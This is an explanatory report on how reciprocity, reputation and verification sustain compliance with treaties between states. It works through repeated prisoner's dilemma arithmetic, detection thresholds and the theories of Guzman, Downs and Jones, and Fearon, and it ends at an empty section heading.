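# Reciprocity, Reputation and Verification: Why States Keep Agreements, and What Happens When Violations Go Unseen

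## How agreements hold when no one can enforce them

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, but no world government enforces it. If a firm breaks a contract, the other party can sue, and the court can seize the firm's assets. A state that breaks a treaty usually faces no court, or one with no police to enforce its rulings. Yet states continue to sign treaties and often comply with them, and scholars of international law and politics have long disagreed about why. Rationalists, who draw on game theory, assume that states are self-interested and comply when they benefit from it. In their account, compliance benefits a state because its partners can make a violator worse off later.

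Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to cap their long-range missiles. Both prefer the cap to an arms race, since missiles cost money and each side's stock frightens the other. But each would most like to have the missiles while the other goes without, and neither can prove in advance that it will keep to the cap. Oye (1985) argues in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states cannot guarantee their promises because they cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority. The fear of a broken promise can then block a deal that would leave everyone better off.

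### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at Rand, a research organisation interested in nuclear strategy, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each invited to inform on the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts. Each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. With missiles in place of prisoners, the payoffs look like this:

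| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A violates** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally written as T, R, P and S. T, the temptation to violate alone, is 5. R, the reward for mutual compliance, is 3. P, the payoff when both violate, is 1, and S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats, is 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the same figures, in dollars, for the game behind his computer tournaments (Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a short version of his 1984 book).

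If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by violating. If B violates, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by violating. Either way, A does better by violating. B faces the same payoffs, so both violate and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Signing a treaty beforehand makes no difference, because it doesn't change the payoffs. Even a government that isn't greedy has a reason to violate if it fears its partner will cheat.

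Not every conflict between states has this structure. If both rivals prefer an arms race to a cap, P is larger than R and there is no bargain to keep. Oye calls this Deadlock. In the opposite case, which he calls Harmony, a state prefers to do what the agreement requires whatever the other side does, so it has no temptation to cheat. Oye cites Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock first when states are in conflict, and Harmony first when they cooperate, before looking for more complicated explanations.

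### What repetition changes

Rival states usually deal with each other repeatedly. They set a military budget every year, and what one does this year can affect what the other does next year. But repetition alone is not enough to sustain an agreement. If both sides know that the tenth round is the last, each will violate in the tenth, since nothing comes after it. Complying in the ninth then cannot secure compliance in the tenth, so each violates in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real people do not behave this way in long games with a fixed end, except in the last few rounds, and takes this as a sign that the argument assumes too much certainty about the other player's rationality. The problem is milder for states because governments generally do not know which round will be their last.

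What matters instead is how much expected future dealings count in a decision made now. Axelrod calls this the shadow of the future. It is measured by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of payoff in the next round. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next round is worth 0.9 now. Oye gives two reasons for such discounting: people value later benefits less, and the relationship may change before the benefits arrive. The mathematics is the same for both, so δ can also stand for the probability of another round. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses this interpretation, under which the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9.

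Now let B adopt the harshest rule available: comply until A's first violation, then never comply again. Game theorists call this the grim trigger. If A always complies, it collects 3 in every round, and the whole stream is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). If A violates now, it collects 5 once. From the next round on B violates, A's best answer is to violate as well, and A collects 1 in each round. That later stream is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. A therefore complies if

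3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 30 and violation 14, so A complies. At δ = 0.3, compliance is worth about 4.3 and violation about 5.4, so A cheats. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6.

The condition depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between payoffs, not on the units. The textbook chapter *Supergames* works the same problem for two firms that keep their prices high, with payoffs five times as large, and also arrives at one half. It also shows that if undercutting the rival is ever profitable, it is profitable at once, because waiting only delays the gain. Applied to treaties, this means that if a state breaks an agreement after keeping it for ten years, either the payoffs or the weight it gives to the future must have changed.

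A larger temptation requires a higher δ, at least 0.75 if T is 9 instead of 5. S is not in the formula because the violator never receives it. It still matters to a state that is unsure of its partner, and Oye counts a smaller loss from being cheated among the things that make cooperation more likely. The grim trigger holds A to 1 in every later round, the lowest payoff B can force on it. With T at 5, no other punishment inside the game can therefore work at a δ below 0.5, and milder ones often need a higher δ.

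### What shortens the shadow

Several features of politics lower δ. Oye suggests that leaders in their final term discount the future more than leaders who expect to win again. A government that may fall soon has the same reason to take a gain now and leave the consequences to its successor. An expected end to the relationship also weakens cooperation, since both sides can foresee a period when threatening to stop cooperating will carry little weight.

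The most serious case is a violation that could win the contest outright. Oye observes that when attackers have the advantage, states considering a surprise attack are close to playing a game only once, because the attack changes the options and payoffs of every later round. Annual military budgets are different, because one side's increase leaves the other free to respond the next year. If A expects a violation to bring victory, B's threat to stop complying in later decades won't deter it, however highly A values those decades.

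δ also depends on how long a round lasts, and a round lasts as long as it takes the other side to find a violation and respond. Suppose A values each year at 0.8 of the one before. If B responds after three years, the effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, and the agreement just holds. If B needs four years the figure is about 0.41, and it fails, although neither government has become any less patient. Axelrod argues on these lines that quick detection stabilises cooperation by bringing the next move closer.

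His best-known example is from the western front in the First World War. Soldiers in opposing trenches had no treaty and no reason to like each other, but they often disobeyed their commanders and avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. The same small units were opposite each other for long periods, so the next day a unit that broke the understanding would still be facing the soldiers it had shot at.

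A high δ makes compliance possible but does not guarantee it. If A expects B to violate in every round whatever happens, A's best reply is to violate in every round too. Mutual violation is therefore also an equilibrium, as the university handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The folk theorem implies that mutual compliance in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all, can be an equilibrium when δ is high enough. A treaty can help even though it changes no payoffs, by specifying which of these many patterns both sides should expect and what counts as a departure from it.

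### Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation

The grim trigger is an extreme form of reciprocity, which means responding to a violation by ceasing to comply. Reciprocity is one of three incentives in legal scholar Andrew Guzman's theory, along with retaliation and reputation. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson, 2009) explains and criticises this theory. Retaliation is a separate act of punishment that also harms the punisher, such as trade sanctions. Reputation is what other states believe about how reliably a state keeps its commitments. If state A builds more missiles than an agreement allows, state B may resume building its own (reciprocity) or close its market to A's exports (retaliation), and a third state may decline to sign an unrelated agreement with A (reputation).

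Reciprocity takes little effort and needs no outside help, but it does not suit every treaty. No government can credibly threaten to mistreat its own people because another government mistreats its people. When a treaty provides a benefit that everyone shares, such as clean air, the injured states cannot exclude the violator from it.

Retaliation can reach such cases, but the state that retaliates bears the burden while every party gains from the punishment. Thompson describes this as a "sanctioners' dilemma." He models a violator, a powerful state that might punish it, and a third state that represents everyone else. The powerful state acts only if the violation hurts it more than imposing sanctions would. Sanctions would lose it money and trade, and would also hurt it politically if the third state sees them as aggression and opposes them. The threat deters only if sanctions would hurt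 the violator more than compliance does.

Thompson is more hopeful about this than Guzman. A dominant state may gain enough from a rule to defend it alone, and international institutions can make this politically easier by establishing that a violation occurred. He also cautions that the historical record makes sanctions look weaker than they are, because the sanctions historians can count are mostly those imposed after a threat had failed. That is a fair point, but successful threats are hard to confirm because they leave little evidence.

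Reputation operates outside the agreement. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that a reputation for compliance is valuable because it makes a state's promises believable, which lets the state reach agreements it otherwise could not. In the arithmetic above, retaliation and reputation both increase the loss that follows a violation. If sanctions reduced A's gain by 1 in the round in which it cheats, T would fall to 4 and the threshold would fall from 0.5 to one third.

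### Watching, judging and answering

All three incentives depend on information, and newspapers often confuse three terms for how states gather and act on it. Monitoring is gathering information about what the parties are doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether a party is complying. Enforcement is penalizing a violator to bring about compliance. For example, a satellite that photographs A's missile silos is monitoring. Analysts verify compliance when they compare the count with the treaty limit, and if they conclude that A has exceeded it, B can enforce the treaty by penalizing A.

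Each can fail while the others work. Oye gives the example of the Basic Principles Agreement, where the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different ideas of what would count as a violation, a disagreement that better photographs would not have settled. Enforcement can also fail for domestic reasons, even after a clear finding of a violation. Oye notes that arms manufacturers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the cancellation would reciprocate a rival's restraint, so a government may be unable to adjust its policy to what the other side does.

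Reading the record also requires distinguishing compliance from effectiveness. A state complies when it does what a rule requires, and a rule is effective to the extent that it changes what the state does. Members of the International Whaling Convention fully observed the quotas that its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. Conversely, a state that promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 40 per cent has violated its obligation, but may have done far more than it would have done without one.

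High compliance may only mean that states promised what they already intended to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), in response to scholars who had found that compliance was generally good and owed little to enforcement. A treaty that requires nothing new is a case of Harmony. Its parties would comply whether or not anyone was watching, so their compliance doesn't show what states do when they are tempted to break an agreement.

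### The assumption in the arithmetic

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the unstated assumption that B learns of every violation by the end of the round in which it happens. This was nearly true in the trenches, where soldiers knew at once when the other side had opened fire. It is also true in the bare game, because a player who receives 0 instead of 3 can work out what the other player did. But it is often false for treaties. Extra missiles in a warehouse, for example, do the other side no visible harm until a crisis comes.

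If B never finds out and goes on complying, A collects 5 in every round instead of 3, so cheating is the better choice at any value of δ. When detection is possible but not certain, the δ needed to keep A complying rises as the chance of detection falls. Oye concludes that the link between present conduct and later reprisals weakens where states cannot reliably detect violations. Axelrod goes further, arguing that an arms control agreement can be stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate to the point where no response would be effective.

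This reasoning leads to two claims. The first is that a state loses nothing by a violation that nobody detects. The second is that weak verification erodes cooperation, because a state that cannot see whether its partner is complying has less reason to comply itself. The second claim does not automatically follow from the first, since states may have reasons to keep an agreement that do not depend on detection.

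## Reciprocity: complying because the other side will answer

A government that adopted the grim trigger would permanently lose the whole agreement over a single violation. Tit for tat, the best-known milder rule, has a player comply in the first round and then copy the other side's latest move (Axelrod, 2000). Under a missile cap, B would comply in the first year. If A then exceeded the cap, B would exceed it the year after, and would return to it one year after A did.

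### Tit for tat

Axelrod's tournaments made tit for tat famous. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest of the fourteen entries and had the highest total score. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit for tat won again, although the entrants knew it was the program to beat. It can't outscore an opponent in any single match, because it never violates first. It won overall because it settled into mutual compliance with many opponents, while more aggressive programs kept punishing each other.

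Axelrod attributes tit for tat's success to four traits. It never violates first, it answers a violation at once, it resumes cooperation when the other side returns to compliance, and an opponent can easily see what it is doing. The players don't have to trust each other, exchange promises or care about each other's welfare, so even hostile states can use it. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, observes that where there is no common government, whatever produces cooperation must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. Tit for tat is consistent with both because a state can follow it without anyone's help or permission.

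The tournaments don't prove that tit for tat is best against every opponent. Against a program that never complies, it loses the first round and gains nothing in return. Because its punishment is mild, it also requires more patience from governments than the grim trigger does. Suppose A violates once and then goes back to the cap. With the payoffs used earlier, A gets 5, then 0 while B retaliates, and then 3 again, instead of the 3 per round it would get by complying. A gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so it complies only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.67. Under the grim trigger, a δ of 0.5 was enough. A government with a δ of 0.6 would therefore keep an agreement under the grim trigger but break it under tit for tat.

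### Exchange with a partner, exchange within a group

Keohane distinguishes two forms of reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value, as when A scraps a hundred missiles because B scraps a hundred. Tit for tat is an example. In diffuse reciprocity, a state contributes to a group without expecting an equal return from any one member, and keeps contributing as long as the group works. Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic exchange, where the parties specify exactly what each will give and need no trust, with looser social exchange within a general pattern of obligation. Diffuse reciprocity need not be altruistic. Keohane thinks a useful concept of reciprocity has to be consistent with self-interest, and that egoists can conform to at least some norms.

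Specific reciprocity requires the partners to agree on what counts as equal, which is easier with missiles than with trade concessions. The director-general of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, complained in 1984 that the search for reciprocity "now threatens to set back the process" of opening markets. He thought it made no economic sense for a country to answer foreign barriers by burdening its own economy. Keohane accepts the economic argument but notes that a country may still be politically prudent to wait before opening its own markets, if waiting induces other countries to open theirs sooner.

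The two forms also require different information. To follow tit for tat, B must know what A did last. No other state needs to know, which is one reason Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, distinguish the victim's response from reputation among other states. In diffuse reciprocity, a member can usually see whether the group still works without knowing who has stopped contributing. The arrangement may therefore survive with weaker monitoring, but for the same reason a member has less cause to fear that its own violation will end it.

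### What lengthens the shadow of the future

Axelrod and Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), name four conditions that make the shadow of the future effective: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about the others' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. Regular stakes matter because a state that keeps an agreement through many small rounds may still break it when one round is worth far more than the rest. The last two conditions concern monitoring. However patient a government is, its partner can respond only to violations it knows about, and each month of delay adds to what a violator gains before the response.

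States can create some of these conditions deliberately. Oye recommends dividing a large deal into smaller exchanges. If one country buys a billion barrels of oil from another for thirty billion dollars in a single exchange, whichever side moves second is strongly tempted to keep both the oil and the money. A long series of small payments and deliveries puts only one instalment at risk at a time, and a violator still loses all later instalments. Two armies can withdraw from a disputed border in stages for the same reason.

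Reciprocity can work even when both sides know when their dealings will end. Keohane cites work by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson in which a little uncertainty between the players makes reciprocity rational in a game of fixed length.

### How much detection is enough to deter

In the tournaments, each program received its opponent's last move. Suppose instead that B discovers a violation with probability p in the round it happens, and otherwise never learns of it. To keep the arithmetic short, assume B follows the grim trigger.

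If A violates once, it gains T − R in that round, which is 2. If B discovers the violation, both sides violate from the next round on. A then gets 1 instead of 3 each time, a loss of R − P, which is also 2. The first of those losses is worth 2δ today, the next 2δ², and so on, and the whole series sums to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). A suffers it only with probability p. Compliance therefore pays if

T − R ≤ p × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ),

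which rearranges to

p ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

With these payoffs T − R and R − P are equal, so they cancel and leave p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

| δ | What discovery costs A | Lowest p at which A complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | none is enough |

At δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to cancel the gain from a violation, because A would lose nine times that gain if discovered. A state that plans to cheat every year until it is caught faces the same threshold, because both the gain and the risk recur each year. At 11 per cent a year, it has about a 31 per cent chance of cheating for ten years without being caught.

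Patience and detection can thus substitute for each other, within limits. A government with a short horizon may still comply if it is nearly certain to be caught, and a patient one may comply under fairly poor monitoring. But no amount of patience is enough when p = 0, because the expected loss is zero, and even certain detection fails when δ is below the grim trigger's threshold of 0.5. A larger temptation raises the detection needed throughout. If T is 9, for example, the requirement at δ = 0.9 rises from 11 to 33 per cent.

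Detection can also be certain but late. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this with a detection lag Δ, the time before the other state can detect a violation and respond to it. Two states divide a benefit of 1 a year, so that one receives z and the other 1 − z. A violator collects a larger amount, a, until the lag runs out. After that both sides stop complying and each bears a cost c a year for good. If r is the rate at which a state discounts the future, with a small r meaning a long shadow, the state that receives z complies when

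rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − z)).

The other state faces the same condition with 1 − z in place of z, and the agreement holds only if both conditions do.

With a = 2, c = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the agreement survives a lag of up to 6.9 years if the states split the benefit evenly. If one state receives only 0.2, it will violate once the lag exceeds 5.1 years. Fearon makes the general point that lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by reneging, although a state that would suffer badly without any agreement will put up with worse terms. An unequal treaty therefore needs quicker detection than an equal one. The lag also includes the time needed to respond, so a photograph that arrives within a week is of limited use to a government that needs three years to restart its production line.

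### What the threshold takes for granted

An 11 per cent chance of detection is enough only under generous assumptions. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would eventually end an agreement that both sides were keeping if punishment were permanent. False alarms are the main reason to prefer more forgiving rules. The calculation also assumes that B doesn't notice the harm. If a treaty forbids something that hurts its partners immediately and visibly, such as closing a strait to their ships, p is close to 1 even without inspectors.

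Permanent punishment is also hard to believe in because B loses as much from it as A does, and after a few years both would rather return to 3 a round than stay at 1. If A expects B to relent after five rounds, then at δ = 0.9 A loses about 7.4 from being discovered instead of 18, and the probability of detection needed to deter A rises to 27 per cent. If A expects B to relent after one round, it loses only 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gained, so even certain detection won't deter it. The threshold therefore depends on how long A expects the punishment to last, as well as on δ and p.

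Finally, the calculation assumes that B will still be able to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of a civil war that ends in a power-sharing deal. The faction that gains control of the state may use it to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently, in which case their threat to retaliate does not deter it. He says the same problem arises between rival states whenever their current dealings change their relative bargaining power in the future.

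### When ceasing to comply is a poor answer

Reciprocity works best in a treaty between two rivals. In a treaty with many parties, a member can't easily stop complying towards the violator alone. If a fishing nation exceeds its quota and its neighbours exceed theirs in reply, they deplete the stock further and hurt every country that kept to the limit. Axelrod and Keohane call the difficulty of punishing violators in large groups the sanctioning problem. Members may be unable to identify the cheater or to punish it without harming others, and each may prefer to leave the punishment to someone else.

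A treaty can avoid part of this problem if its benefits can be withheld from one member at a time. A country hurt by an illegal tariff, for example, can raise its own tariffs against the offender alone. When the benefits can't be withheld this way, someone has to punish the violator by other means. According to Thompson, a self-interested state might do so if it expects to benefit from a rule for many years and fears that one violation will lead to others until the whole arrangement collapses. This makes punishment more likely but doesn't remove the sanctioners' dilemma.

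Human rights treaties are the extreme case of reciprocity's limits, because a threat to copy the violation isn't credible. Keohane describes a related limit that applies beyond these treaties: reciprocity is unavailable when one side won't copy the other's actions, even if doing so would have produced an agreement. For example, after Shiite hijackers seized an American airliner in June 1985, many ethical doctrines would have condemned the United States for taking innocent Shiites hostage in return. A defender of conditional compliance can accept both limits, because other incentives may support such treaties, but the theory then explains fewer treaties than its success in the prisoner's dilemma might suggest.

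### A long shadow can delay agreement

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the terms of cooperation are already settled. Fearon objects that states first have to choose among many possible agreements, which they rank differently, and that the shadow of the future affects this choice too. States have more reason to bargain hard over a treaty that will bind them for decades than over one that will lapse in a year.

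He models the negotiation as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals, x and y, and each state prefers a different one, though both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give way, and both bear the costs of having no agreement while they wait. The prize for winning is the yearly difference between the deals, added up over the future, or (x − y)/r. When r is small this prize is very large, and conceding next year is almost as good as conceding today. Both states therefore bargain harder. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

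(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of going without a deal. In Fearon's numerical example the stake is 1, each state loses 5 a year, and both discount at 10 per cent. The average wait is then one year, and they agree within that year about 63 per cent of the time. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait, and at 1 per cent it reaches ten years.

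Fearon applies this to the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union expected to deal with each other for a long time, so simple cooperation theory would predict that they would try to improve verification and end the arms race. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestrained arms race to any conceivable agreement, which would make this a case of Deadlock. Fearon thinks these officials saw the race as costly but expected to outlast their rival. He cites John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who wanted to hold out for better terms and argued in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output".

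Reciprocity also depended on monitoring. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that disarmament could not be enforced without inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviets refused them because they expected the inspectors to spy. "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman. After six years of talks on a ban on all nuclear tests, the two sides settled in 1963 for a narrower treaty that needed no inspectors on the ground. Each could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could resume its own tests in reply. Reconnaissance satellites then allowed the two sides to negotiate limits on missiles and missile defences in the SALT I talks, where the main disputes were about which weapons to count and how many to allow.

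This history makes negotiations a misleading sample. States that expect any deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously, so the talks scholars can study come mostly from areas where monitoring already looked feasible. Even if negotiators in those talks worried little about cheating, it could still be a major obstacle in general. Drezner (2000) found that cheating was the main obstacle in a different setting, economic sanctions that several countries impose together. Those coalitions failed because private firms evaded the sanctions or governments backed out, not because of bargaining over terms.

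Fearon is cautious about his result. He had no good way to compare how much different leaders discount the future, so his historical cases illustrate the argument but don't properly test it. The model also allows only two deals. If states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement however patient the states are. With private information, the prediction varies by model. In talks among many states, a holdout also risks exclusion. France and Germany used that threat against Britain in the negotiations over the Single European Act by raising the prospect of their own free trade area.

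The objection doesn't affect the detection threshold, because it concerns which agreement states reach and when. But in Fearon's model, better monitoring can create a dispute over which deal to adopt. If neither deal is enforceable, there is nothing worth bargaining over, and if only one is, the other side has no reason to resist it. The dispute arises once monitoring is good enough to make both enforceable. A government that pays for better satellites may then have to argue over which missiles to count, as the two superpowers did in SALT I.

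## Reputation: why only violations that are seen change beliefs

Reciprocity can work even if only the injured partner learns of a violation, but the violator's reputation suffers only if the states that might sign its next agreement learn of it too.

Scholars had long assumed that governments keep agreements partly to protect their reputations, but Downs and Jones complained in 2002 that nobody had justified the idea in detail. Guzman set out to explain how states acquire a reputation for compliance, how they lose it and how it affects what they do. He developed the theory in a 2002 article, *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law*, a 2006 essay, and the 2008 book *How International Law Works*.

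### What a good reputation buys

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, points out that a state whose promises are believed also gets better terms in the agreements it reaches. Suppose A offers B a commitment worth 100 to B if A keeps it and nothing if A breaks it. B should be willing to give as much as 90 in return if it thinks A is 90 per cent likely to keep the commitment, but no more than 50 if it thinks the chance is 50 per cent. The better reputation is worth up to 40 to A in this negotiation, and it can help A again in later ones. A state that expects many negotiations therefore has more reason to resist a tempting violation than a state that expects few.

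In the 1840s American states agreed to repay foreign creditors who could no longer sue them in federal court. Downs and Jones cite William English's explanation of the repayments, which centres on concern for reputation. Debt is a favourable case for the theory because a lender knows at once when a payment fails to arrive.

### Expected violations and easy promises

A state doesn't become more trusted by promising to do what it was going to do anyway. Guzman imagines Iceland and Lesotho signing a treaty not to invade each other. Both would comply, and nobody would trust either of them more for it. Some violations don't change beliefs either. A country in a civil war may break an environmental treaty because its officials can't safely reach parts of its territory. Other states would expect this, so they would have no reason to think worse of it.

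Guzman's model starts from the cost of complying, meaning what a state gives up by keeping its promise, leaving reputation aside. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as this cost is no greater than some amount X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower amount, Y. After each decision, they compare what the state did with what they expected and revise their opinion of it only if the two differ.

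Suppose other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply when the burden of compliance is below 8, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only when it is below 3. If the burden is 10, they expect anyone to violate, so a violation damages nobody's reputation. If it is 1, they expect everyone to comply, so compliance at most makes them slightly more confident in what they already believed about a state. Reputations are really tested when the burden is between 3 and 8. At 5, a state with a good reputation damages it by violating, while a state with a bad reputation improves it by complying.

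Reputation therefore offers no protection against the largest temptations, because everyone already expects states to give in to them. Guzman admits that this fits poorly with the lawyers' doctrine that all legal obligations are equally binding, but he sees no problem in it for a theory of rational choice.

In the model, other states also know what the state in question gives up by complying, and they see what it does. Guzman acknowledged that these were strong assumptions, and in 2006 he listed the role of information among the open questions. In his 2008 paper, he discusses the connection between better information and more effective reputational sanctions.

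If other states can't see every violation, the model implies that a state can improve its reputation even as it breaks a promise. Suppose a state with a bad reputation faces a compliance cost of 5 and cheats in secret. Its partners expected a violation and find none. If they assume it complied, its reputation improves. Sensible partners would be more careful because they know their monitoring misses some violations, but they would still have to decide how much a clean record should change their beliefs.

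### Ten years without a finding

Suppose B thinks there is a 0.8 chance that A is reliable. Reliable states never cheat, and unreliable ones cheat in half of all years, at random. B discovers a violation with probability p in the year it happens, and never mistakes compliance for a violation. An unreliable state then gets through a year without a finding with probability 1 − 0.5p, either because it complied or because B missed the violation. It gets through ten years with probability (1 − 0.5p)¹⁰, while a reliable state is certain to. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives B's belief that A is reliable after ten clean years:

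0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5p)¹⁰).

| p | Chance that an unreliable state has ten clean years | B's belief after ten clean years | Clean years before B's belief reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 0.999 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.99 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.87 | 31 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.8 | never |

An unreliable state cheats about five times in the decade, but at p = 0.1 it will probably still finish with a clean record. B's belief that the state is reliable then rises from 0.8 to 0.87. This is reasonable, because a clean record is some evidence of honesty even under weak monitoring, and B can't know that the evidence is misleading in this case. At p = 0, a clean record is no evidence of honesty, so B's belief stays at 0.8.

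Weak monitoring also hurts an honest state. B's belief about it is the same 0.87, because its record looks exactly like that of a state that cheated without being caught. Ten years of perfect compliance earn it about as much trust as one clean year would at p = 0.9. If B must be 95 per cent sure before it signs a more ambitious agreement, the honest state has to wait 31 years, compared with three years at p = 0.9. A reliable state therefore has a selfish reason to let inspectors in.

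In the bargaining example, B's belief that A is reliable is 0.8. B thinks A will keep next year's promise with probability 0.9, because an unreliable state also complies half the time, so B will give up to 90 for the promise. If a violation is discovered, B knows that A is unreliable and will give only 50. A then loses 40 in the next negotiation, so the expected loss from a violation is 40p, which is 36 at p = 0.9 but only 4 at p = 0.1. Weaker monitoring also reduces the reward for honesty. Ten clean years raise what B will give from 90 to almost 100 under strong monitoring, but only to about 93 under weak monitoring. As with the detection threshold for reciprocity, the incentive to comply disappears at p = 0.

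For many treaties, the probability p that a violation is seen may be low. Downs and Jones observe that information about compliance is often extremely poor and frequently comes from the states' own reports. A government is unlikely to report a violation it has tried to hide.

The example makes monitoring look more effective by assuming that unreliable states cheat often and at random. If they cheated in only one year in ten, B's belief after ten clean years at p = 0.9 would be 0.91 instead of 0.999. A calculating state is even harder to identify. Downs and Jones describe a model by Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high. Even perfect monitoring of the early rounds would not expose such a player, because it complied in those rounds.

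### One reputation or several

B's belief in the example concerns a single agreement. Downs and Jones reject the traditional theory's assumption that violating one agreement damages a state's standing in all the others, because states behave so differently under different treaties. If the assumption were right, even a minor violation would seriously harm the state. The United States fell behind on its United Nations dues while paying its bills at NATO. Officials in each organisation knew about its conduct in the other but based their policies on how it treated their own.

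They explain this by changes in the burden of compliance. A recession may affect a government's ability to repay its loans differently from its observance of a human rights treaty. If two agreements are vulnerable to different shocks, a violation of one is poor evidence about the other. It also takes a smaller burden to make a state break an agreement it values little than one it values highly. A violation should therefore make other states doubt only those of the violator's agreements that face similar shocks and that it values no more than the one it broke.

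When a few Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince, an American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he saw any need to reassure Germany that the United States would still defend it. The Germans would not have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally. A small state that saw the United States abandon another small state would have more reason to worry. In trade agreements and alliances, where members can withhold the benefits from a single partner, reputation therefore protects strong states more than weak ones.

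Governments sometimes punish a violation in one area by acting in another, as they did when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for breaking its agreement on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones don't count this as a reputational loss, because the sanctioning states chose measures that would hurt Iraq most. A state that doubted Iraq's word would instead reduce cooperation where another broken promise could do that state the most harm. In this report's terms, the sanctions were retaliation. Scholars often credit reputation with cooperation that may rest on reciprocity, and the difference matters for policy. If a state keeps its agreements because of how the injured partner would respond, and that partner already knows about the violations, publicising them more widely will add little.

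The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner used the argument about multiple reputations in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the book that Guzman's 2006 essay answers. They accepted that reputation helps to sustain treaties between two states but were sceptical about treaties among many. Guzman replies that if a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more than it would damage a general one that also reflected dozens of other treaties. A state that hopes to sign more trade agreements then has a stronger reason to keep its present ones. Guzman accepts that, by the same reasoning, a state that wants no further environmental agreements has little reason to keep the ones it has. His reply therefore supports the view that reputation influences states, but not the traditional theory that it is a broad deterrent.

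Goldsmith and Posner also pointed out that some treaties are obsolete, that governments care about other reputations, which may conflict with a reputation for legal compliance, and that compliance varies from treaty to treaty. Guzman replies that nobody expects other states to keep an obsolete treaty, so breaking it surprises no one. A government that values a reputation for toughness has to weigh it against a reputation for compliance. Compliance varies, he argues, because the other advantages and disadvantages of complying vary. Reputation, he writes, "puts a thumb on the scale", and sometimes that is enough to change the decision.

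Survey experiments in the United States and South Korea suggest how far reputational damage spreads. In *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019), American respondents read that South Korea had signed a security treaty promising not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent organisation had found South Korea mistreating captured North Korean agents, and others that it had found South Korea complying. All then judged whether South Korea would keep a new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime. Those who had read about the violation were more doubtful, but such doubts were weaker the further the new agreement was from the subject of the original treaty. This fits Guzman's comparison of reputational damage to ripples on a lake and is close to what Downs and Jones would predict.

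South Koreans were asked instead what they thought Americans would believe. They expected the damage to spread to distant areas of law, but it mostly did not. A government that overestimates the damage to its reputation may still keep an agreement, because deterrence depends on the consequences it expects. However, the respondents were ordinary citizens of two allied countries, and experienced diplomats may judge the danger more accurately. Respondents were also told what the monitors had found, so the experiment did not address the problem of detecting violations.

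### Governments come and go

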